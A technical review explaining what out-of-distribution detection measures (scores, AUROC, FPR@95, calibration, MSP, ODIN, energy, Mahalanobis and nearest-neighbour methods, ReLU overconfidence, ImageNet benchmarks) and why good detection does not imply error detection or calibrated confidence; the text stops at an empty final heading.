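# What out-of-distribution detection measures, and whether it supports trust in model confidence under distribution shift

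## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and what a user of a model needs to know

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that aims to recognise inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs cannot answer "neither", so it will label a photograph of a truck as one or the other, possibly with high probability. An OOD detector computes a number for each input and flags the input when that number suggests it is unfamiliar. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and give the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene or an object absent from its training data. Several related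 fields, such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition, have much the same goal.

People who rely on a model usually want to know whether its answer is wrong or, if they can't be certain, how likely it is to be right. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether the program has misread a scan. Out-of-distribution detection research addresses a different question, whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but readers often take its results as answers to the other two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warned that very good detection results "can give a false impression of safety", and much of the reason is clear from the definitions.

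### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. In a benchmark, researchers label whole datasets as ID or OOD. For example, they train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and take the ID inputs from its test set. They then label SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as OOD and count every image in it as one the detector should flag.

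"Another source" covers two different situations. Write P(x) for the distribution of inputs and P(y|x) for the probability that y is the correct label for input x. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The inputs look different, but one of the model's classes is still correct. Under new-class shift, also called semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the model's classes, so every answer the model can give is wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier of cats and dogs. If the dogs in the training images sat on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift. A fox is a new class, even if it looks like a dog. Covariate shift is routine in medicine. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality,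 acquisition protocol and patient group as things that can differ between centres without changing the class of the target.

A good classifier should recognise the dog in the raincoat but decline to classify the fox. Yang and colleagues describe a similar division in research, where work on covariate shift mostly tests whether models still answer correctly, while detection work focuses on new classes, for which the model should make no prediction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and covariate shift as separate axes that need separate detectors, one to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept and another to warn that night has fallen and that performance on familiar categories may drop.

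Researchers use the term more loosely than this. Tamang and colleagues call test data OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the operational design domain as its reference point, which is the range of conditions for which a system's makers claim that it is safe. Even a slightly brightened photograph can count as ID or OOD, depending on the definition. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the standard definition, a difference in distribution, and separate four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

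Loose usage also makes it easy to confuse the first two questions. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts unfamiliar breeds of dog as OOD and also states that "a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". That is true of the fox but false of any unfamiliar breed that the classifier still labels "dog". The notes also reproduce a counterexample. Researchers asked Claude, a model that takes both pictures and text, where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. Claude still answered "Kyoto, Japan" when the picture was blurred to the second and third of five levels, and answered Lake Como at the fourth.

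### Scores, thresholds and the usual figures

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The score may use the classifier's features, logits or probabilities. The features are the internal vector from which the classifier computes the logits, and the logits are the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. The simplest probability-based score is the probability of the top class. Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar. In the examples below, a high score means familiar, and the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold.

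The right threshold depends on the application, so researchers usually report a figure that covers all thresholds. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing which two groups it compares. For OOD detection, the groups are ID inputs and OOD inputs. For failure detection, the task of flagging inputs that the model answers wrongly, whatever their source, the groups are right answers and wrong answers. The same score therefore has two AUROCs, which can differ.

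The second standard figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Papers differ, however, on which class they treat as positive. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, use ID, which gives the definition above. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use OOD, so their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) also uses this reversed version, under the name FAR95.

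The difference can be large. For example, a detector might score 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, with ten of the ID inputs scoring below every OOD input and the other ninety scoring above them all. To accept 95 ID inputs, the threshold must be below every OOD score, so FPR@95 is 100%. To catch 95 OOD inputs, the detector wrongly flags only the ten low-scoring ID inputs, so the reversed figure is 10%. The AUROC is 0.9 either way.

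### Six inputs

A small example shows that the first two questions are different. A classifier labels six inputs, three from its training distribution and three from another.

| Input | Source | Familiarity score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | ID | 0.8 | wrong |
| 3 | ID | 0.7 | right |
| 4 | OOD | 0.3 | right |
| 5 | OOD | 0.2 | wrong |
| 6 | OOD | 0.1 | right |

Every ID input scores above every OOD input, so the AUROC for ID against OOD is 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two sources without error, and FPR@95 is zero.

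Comparing each of the four right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer at 0.9 scores higher than both wrong ones. The right answers at 0.7 and 0.3 each score higher than only the wrong one at 0.2, and the right answer at 0.1 scores higher than neither. The right answer therefore ranks higher in four of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Flagging every answer below 0.5 catches one wrong answer, but it also flags two right ones and misses the wrong one at 0.8.

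Some of the answers on the OOD inputs are right, so this must be covariate shift. If inputs 4 to 6 belonged to new classes instead, all three answers would be wrong, and the right answers, at 0.9 and 0.7, would score higher than the wrong ones in seven of eight pairs. The AUROC for right against wrong answers would rise to 0.875. The scores would be the same, so the detection AUROC would still be 1.0 and would not show that the kind of shift had changed.

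The third question concerns confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports or that someone reads off its outputs. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. One cannot check this on a single answer, only on a collection. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

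ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where b runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a user treats the six scores in the table as confidences and sorts them into two bins divided at 0.5. Average confidence is 0.8 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower, but accuracy is two thirds in both, so the ECE is 0.30, which is very poor. If the scores were instead, in the same order, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64, all six would be in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.665 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the ECE would fall to about 0.002. Both AUROCs would stay the same because an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration.

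Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking either. The new confidences are nearly perfect by ECE but useless for picking out the two errors. Valdenegro-Toro describes the extreme case of a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which of its answers are wrong.

### The best possible score for each question

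A better out-of-distribution detector would not necessarily resolve these conflicts or find the model's errors, because in theory the ideal score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is a different quantity from the ideal score for detecting errors.

For the first question the ideal score is the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID),

which measures how much more typical the input is of the other source than of the training source. (It runs from familiar to unfamiliar, so a detector flags high values.) The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics from 1933, guarantees that for any tolerated rate of false alarms on ID inputs, a threshold on this ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out what the ratio leaves out: it depends only on the two input densities, and the labels and the cost of mistakes appear nowhere in it. Nor does the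 classifier. The ratio would be the same for an excellent classifier and for a broken one.

For the second question, the ideal score is P(error|x), the probability that the model's answer to this input is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and declining to answer incurs a loss of c, somewhere between 0 and 1. Answering has an expected loss of P(error|x), so the model should decline exactly when P(error|x) exceeds c. This is Chow's rejection rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Letting a model decline in this way is called selective classification, and the share of inputs it still answers is its coverage. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, formulated a single problem that penalises both making errors on ID inputs and accepting OOD inputs. Setting the penalty for OOD inputs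 to zero gives Chow's rule, and ignoring errors on ID inputs gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

The two ideals can disagree almost completely. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional prediction problem in which they knew every relevant quantity exactly. One region had sparse training data and another had very noisy outcomes. They used each ideal score to reject the worst 20% of inputs. The ideal detector rejected the region with sparse data, and the ideal score for avoiding error rejected the noisy region. Of the inputs that either score rejected, at most 1% were rejected by both. They designed the problem to keep such regions apart, so the result is little evidence of how common such disagreement is.

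Their tests on real data suggest that the disagreement also occurs outside toy problems. They ranked fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty, first by OOD detection and then by how well each found the inputs where the model's expected error most exceeded that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, a set of test images with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the OOD images were similar to the ID ones and 0.04 when they were very different (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones). On a dataset of faces labelled by age, the corresponding correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

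The missing classifier also matters in practice. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), models had to learn a function of two coordinates that repeats each time the squared distance from the origin increases by a fixed amount. The training data covered only part of one cycle. A detector based on distance to the nearest training point rejected all the queries farther out, although for 56.3% of them the training data and the repetition together determined the answer. A formula that had captured the repetition answered those queries with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same queries, even though the function always stays between −1 and 1. Rejecting these queries was therefore a false alarm for the formula but justified for the networks, although the inputs and their distances from the training data were identical.

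### How the questions connect

Different does not mean unrelated. If each input comes either from the ID source or from the OOD source, the probability of error splits into two parts:

P(error|x) = P(OOD|x) · P(error|x, OOD) + P(ID|x) · P(error|x, ID)

P(OOD|x) is the probability that this input came from the other source, and P(ID|x) is the remainder, 1 − P(OOD|x). This is where the detector comes in. If a share π of all incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

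P(OOD|x) = π·r(x) / (π·r(x) + 1 − π).

The right-hand side rises with r(x), so the likelihood ratio and P(OOD|x) put inputs in the same order. But P(OOD|x) also depends on π, the share of inputs that are OOD, which the user of a deployed model rarely knows. A ratio of 9 means a 90% chance that the input is OOD if half of all inputs are, 50% if a tenth are, and about 8% if one in a hundred is.

P(error|x, ID) is the chance of a mistake on an in-distribution input. It is high for ambiguous or difficult inputs, such as an image of a small, badly lit animal that might be a cat or a dog. P(error|x, OOD) is the chance of a mistake on an out-of-distribution input, and it is the term that depends on the kind of shift.

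Under new-class shift, P(error|x, OOD) equals 1 because no available answer is correct. For an input with P(OOD|x) = 0.9 and an in-distribution error probability of 0.05, the total error probability is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.905, and the user should disregard the answer. Under covariate shift, P(error|x, OOD) may be small. If the model is as accurate on the changed input as on familiar ones, the total is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.05. Both inputs have the same detection score, but the first is about 18 times as likely to receive a wrong answer.

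Under the strict definition of covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both sources. The model also gives the same answer to the same picture wherever it came from, so the two error terms are equal and P(OOD|x) drops out of the formula. Covariate shift can still substantially raise the model's error rate by increasing the share of inputs it handles badly. A detector helps with that only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs are also the difficult ones, which has to be established by experiment for each model and each shift.

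Even when every OOD input belongs to a new class, the detector's order is not the order of risk. Compare an input that has a 30% chance of being OOD and would otherwise be easy with one that has a 10% chance of being OOD and would otherwise be a toss-up between two classes. The detector ranks the first as more suspect. The error probabilities are 0.30 and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. Putting the new-class version of the formula into Chow's rule and rearranging shows what the model should do instead, which is to decline when

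P(error|x, ID) + k · r(x) > c, with k = (1 − c)·π / (1 − π).

The best rule is a weighted sum of the two ideal scores. Franc and colleagues proved a result of the same form for a somewhat different objective, in which the user's priorities determine the weight and π need not be known. Therefore, no detector used alone is optimal for a model that faces both hard familiar inputs and new classes.

They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no learning algorithm trained only on ID examples can be guaranteed to get close to this best rule for every possible OOD distribution, however many examples it receives. This is because ID data give no information about the numerator of r(x), which depends on the OOD distribution. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both address this by collecting unlabelled inputs, a mixture of ID and OOD, from the place where the model will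 run, and estimating the ratio from those. The estimate works for the sampled mixture, but the mixture may be different in another hospital or season.

The third question requires more information than the second. The ideal answer to both is 1 − P(error|x), but flagging errors requires only the order of these probabilities, while acting on "90% sure" requires their values. Developers normally check calibration on ID data, so the check covers only the ID error term. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on every input and is right on 90% of ID inputs. If one input in five in use belongs to a new class, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and its accuracy falls to 0.8 · 0.9 = 72%, 18 percentage points below its stated confidence. A perfect detector would let the user discard the new-class inputs and restore 90% accuracy on the rest. If the same fifth had come from covariate shift,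 the correct confidence for those inputs could be anything from 0 to 100%, and a perfect detector would not provide that value.

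## The 2016 softmax baseline and the scores that followed it

The simplest detection score is already part of a classifier's ordinary output. The softmax function turns the logits f_k, one for each class k, into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for failure detection on the classifier's own test set and for telling that test set apart from other data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

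### One score, two tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers for images, text and speech, and ran the two tests separately. This is a selection of their AUROCs:

| Classifier | Right vs wrong answers | ID vs OOD inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.97 | 0.85 | letters in printed typefaces |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.95 | photographs of scenes |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 0.87 | 0.91 | photographs of scenes |
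| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.82 | 0.95 | reviews of products |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups, by subject | 0.89 | 0.75 | posts from five other newsgroups |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | 0.96 | 0.61 | weblogs |

Every figure is better than chance, but a good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on the other. For the part-of-speech tagger, MSP was excellent at finding errors but poor at recognising weblog text, which the paper notes is unusually close to the training data. For the film-review classifier, MSP was better at recognising product reviews than at finding errors. The labels "positive" and "negative" also apply to product reviews, so that row shows covariate shift, and the AUROC of 0.95 does not mean that the classifier's answers on product reviews were wrong.

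The detection figures may be slightly too high. The paper describes the ID group in one place as all test images and in another as only the correctly classified ones. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets are the same size, but ID images made up 49% of the mixture with random noise for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, so the misclassified images were probably left out. Those images tend to have a low MSP, so removing them makes the ID group easier to separate from other inputs, but a detector in use can't remove them.

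Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading MSP as a calibrated confidence, writing that softmax probabilities "should not be viewed as a direct representation of confidence". The MNIST classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 86%, and random noise received 91%. Ranking by MSP still worked because right answers usually scored even higher.

One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting likely errors. They attached a second network to a speech classifier and trained it to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones. On recordings with eight kinds of realistic background noise, such as a restaurant or a train, it distinguished clean from noisy speech with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.68 to 0.94 for MSP. Yet the classifier was almost as accurate on the noisy speech, with an average error rate of 30.4%,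 as on the ordinary test set, where the rate was 29.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel still considered the detector useful, since a user may want to know that conditions have changed even when the classifier continues to work about as well.

Later papers took MSP as the baseline to beat, but mostly on OOD detection alone. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, considered only the detection of OOD images. They reasoned that classifying the rest "can be easily done" by running any image that passes the detector through the network, but this does not address the network's errors on familiar images. By 2019 Hendrycks himself, with other colleagues, summarised the 2016 paper as a method for distinguishing an ID dataset from OOD datasets. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, still measured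 failure detection. They tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers and reported an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, but as a diagnostic beside the main figure for separating ID from OOD.

### Scores computed from the logits

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole approach fails in principle. It divides the common scores into two families, logit-based and feature-based. MSP and three well-known successors are logit-based.

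ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, computes its score in three steps:

1. Divide all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and the best results came from values around 1,000.
2. Work out how each pixel affects the logarithm of the top probability, and shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it.
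3. Run the altered image through the network and use its top probability, still at temperature T, as the score.

At a high temperature exp(f/T) is close to 1 + f/T, and the top probability among N classes becomes approximately

(1/N) · (1 + (top logit − average logit) / T).

At a high temperature, the order of the scores depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival. Liang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a high temperature with a photograph of a dog. The classifier's logit for "cat" is also high, because dogs resemble cats, while its logit for "truck" is low. Ordinary softmax gives the image a lower score because of the close rival, even though the image is familiar, and a high temperature largely removes that penalty. The pixel shift helps because it raises the log-probability by roughly ε times the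 total sensitivity to the pixels. Networks tend to be more sensitive on ID images, so the scores of those images rise more.

ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with OOD images cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. It helped much less when the OOD classes resembled the training classes. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, ODIN cut FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

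They also chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from it. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but a user who does not know what OOD inputs to expect has no such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticised this practice and proposed a way to choose ε without OOD data.

The maximum logit score skips the softmax and uses the largest f_k. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them nearly alike. Such a classifier may divide its probability among several similar classes, so a familiar image can get a low MSP only because its exact class is hard to determine. On CIFAR-10 this made almost no difference (an average AUROC of 0.902 against 0.901). With a classifier of 365 kinds of place, the average AUROC over five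 OOD datasets rose from 0.76 to 0.86. About half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 other kinds of place, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed the term from physics and defined

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k / T),

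where they recommend T = 1. Low energy means familiar, so papers usually reverse the sign and use log Σ exp(f_k), the "log-sum-exp" of the logits. It is a smooth version of the maximum logit and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of classes.

Three sets of logits show how these scores can disagree:

| Logits | MSP | Top probability at T = 1,000 | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
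|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.33411 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 0.33411 | 14 | 14.07 |
| (4, 3, −5) | 0.73 | 0.33444 | 4 | 4.31 |

Adding 10 to each of the logits (4, 1, 0) gives (14, 11, 10). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, as does MSP at any temperature. Log-sum-exp rises by 10, so a detector that thresholds it at 10 would accept the prediction from (14, 11, 10) and reject the same prediction from (4, 1, 0).

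The case for the energy score therefore depends on whether the common level of the logits carries information about familiarity. Liu and colleagues argued that it does, because training lowers the energy of the training examples, and they described the score as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Each training step pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down by the same total amount, so the loss does not fix the common level. *ZeroPoint* (2026) objects that adding the same function of the input to all the energies leaves every prediction unchanged but can change which inputs pass an energy threshold. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already used this freedom to treat log-sum-exp as an unnormalised log-density of the inputs, and trained the network accordingly. An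 ordinary classifier is not trained this way, so the success of its energy score is an observed regularity that may not hold for another network.

This regularity holds on common benchmarks. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number that received similar MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exps of 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of MSP reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on house numbers and textures. Newer detectors still commonly use energy. *TriScore* (2026), for example, computes it after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes tend to get larger logits whatever the image.

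The logits (4, 3, −5) matter more for failure detection. Here the classifier has a close second choice, as with a dog that might be a cat. If the softmax probabilities were accurate, this answer would be wrong 27% of the time, against 6% for (4, 1, 0). MSP ranks the two accordingly. The maximum logit is the same for both, and the high-temperature probability and log-sum-exp both rate the riskier prediction as more familiar. For log-sum-exp this follows from an identity:

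log-sum-exp = maximum logit − log(MSP)

When the top logit stays the same, a lower MSP means a higher energy-based familiarity score. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to get rid of low confidence on hard but familiar images, which is a false alarm for OOD detection but a useful warning for failure detection. In practice the top logit also varies and may carry information about errors, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which score detects more errors.

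### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based scores measure how far an input's feature vector lies from those of the training data. The best-known comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features of the training images spread around their class means. The score of an input with features φ(x) is

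M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance counts a deviation in proportion to the usual spread in its direction. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another, unrelated to it, a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first and 16 in the second.

The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all these distributions have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by pointing out that such distributions lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But features with quite different distributions can give the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

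They also shifted the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, but in the direction that raises M(x), and combined the distances from several layers of the network, using weights learned on validation data. Much of the performance came from these two additions. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, FPR@95 was 67.5% with MSP, 13.5% with ODIN and 45.5% with the plain Mahalanobis score. The pixel shift lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 7.7%, and both additions together lowered it to 3.6%.

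Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption and rejected it for the feature vectors of every class. Their method makes no assumption about how the vectors are distributed within a class. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector, where a large distance means the input is unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, they used k = 50. The method still assumes that OOD inputs end up far from the training data in feature space. Sun and colleagues also found that it works poorly on an ordinary classifier's features without the scaling.

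They compared five scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Score | Family | FPR@95 | AUROC, ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | 57.7% | 0.909 |
| ODIN | logits | 38.4% | 0.930 |
| Energy | logits | 38.0% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 37.9% | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbour | features | 29.2% | 0.946 |

The Mahalanobis score ranks second by average FPR@95 and last by AUROC. Its FPR@95 varies widely between sets of scene photographs, from 6% on iSUN to 84% on Places365. The classifier is the same in every row and correctly labels 94.2% of the ID test images. The FPR@95 and AUROC figures don't show which score would best identify the 5.8% it misclassifies.

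### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

All the logit-based scores rely on the network producing smaller or less decisive logits for unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite eventually happens to MSP in ReLU networks, a very common type built with units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If one multiplies almost any input x by a growing factor α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1.

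The proof rests on the shape of the function that such a network computes. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the logits are an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides and applies one affine function in each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A ray from the origin through x therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever. There each logit has the form

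f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x has the fastest-growing logit, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Suppose there are two classes with growth rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and no constants. At α = 10 the lead is 1 and the confidence 73%. At α = 100 the lead is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and the usual pooling. It requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, since their logits would grow at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes only the exceptional directions in which the logits of two classes tie for the fastest growth.

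Raising the temperature does not help, because dividing the logits by T only means that α must be T times larger. The energy score was partly a response to this theorem, but the same formula applies to it. If any logit has a positive growth rate, the maximum logit and log-sum-exp grow without limit as α increases, so the input scores as more and more in-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance works better because the features usually grow along the ray too, moving away from every class mean.

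The main limitation is that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem therefore does not directly explain a confident answer on an image of a house number. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, each of four networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

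Their remedy is to make half the images in each training batch noise and penalise high confidence on them. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way still had an average confidence of 98.5% on noise images that an optimiser had adjusted to raise it. The stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and penalises the confidence there. This cut the average confidence on adjusted noise from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% of a uniform guess among ten classes, without raising the test error. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers also rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but it stayed at about 0.85 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10. The theorem still applies because the trained network is a ReLU network, but the median scaling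 factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offered a different solution, which replaces the network's single set of weights with an approximate probability distribution over weights, possibly only in the last layer, and averages the predictions. Far from the data the logit still grows, but so does the uncertainty about it. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that, in the two-class case, this guarantees only that confidence tends to some constant below 1, which need not be the 50% that would express ignorance. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the negative result to a large family of uncertainty estimates for ReLU classifiers. They proved that these estimates keep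 their level of confidence in regions without training data and so cannot reliably identify OOD inputs.

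## ImageNet benchmarks: what a detection result is made of

Theorems about ReLU networks don't establish how well detectors work on ordinary photographs, so researchers compare detectors on benchmarks. Most large comparisons now use ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to musical instruments. It is part of ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 classes supply many of the images that benchmarks label as OOD. The AUROC in these comparisons depends on the detector, which images count as ID and OOD, and how the classifier was trained.

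### One AUROC from start to finish

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared the test settings of more than 100 papers, found no consistent pattern, and built a common platform for about 40 methods. One of its results is an AUROC of 0.782 for a detector called ASH on ImageNet's "near-OOD" images. ASH sets the smallest of a network's features to zero, rescales the rest, and computes the energy score from what remains. The figure takes five steps:

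1. The classifier is a ready-made ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. It labels 76.2% of the ID test images correctly.
2. The ID inputs are 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Another 5,000 serve for tuning.
3. The OOD inputs form two groups. The near group consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other classes of ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 images that its makers checked one by one). The far group consists of plants (iNaturalist), surface patterns (Textures) and a mixed collection of photographs (OpenImage-O).
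4. ASH needs a setting, the share of features to remove. The platform tries several values on the 5,000 ID tuning images and 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, and keeps the value with the highest AUROC.
5. The platform computes an AUROC for each OOD set and averages them within each group. NINCO therefore counts as much as SSB-hard, which is eight times larger.

These rules are stricter than those of Liang and colleagues, who tuned ODIN on images from the same OOD set they tested it on. But the procedure still requires a sample of OOD images, and here the sample comes from the same collection as one of the far sets.

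Zhang and colleagues sorted OOD sets into "near" and "far" groups by how well existing detectors did on them, because they found it hard to sort the sets by subject when the classifier has 1,000 varied classes. Detectors do worse on the near group partly because the group was defined by detector performance.

These are the AUROCs for four scores on two of the platform's benchmarks:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
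|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH has the best ImageNet figures in the table and the worst CIFAR-10 figures. On ImageNet it beats MSP by 0.105 in the far group but only 0.022 in the near group. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere. They also tested two vision transformers, a newer type of network. These classified about 81% of the ID images correctly, more than the ResNet-50 did, but detection was not noticeably better, and ASH did much worse.

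### Familiar objects among the unfamiliar images

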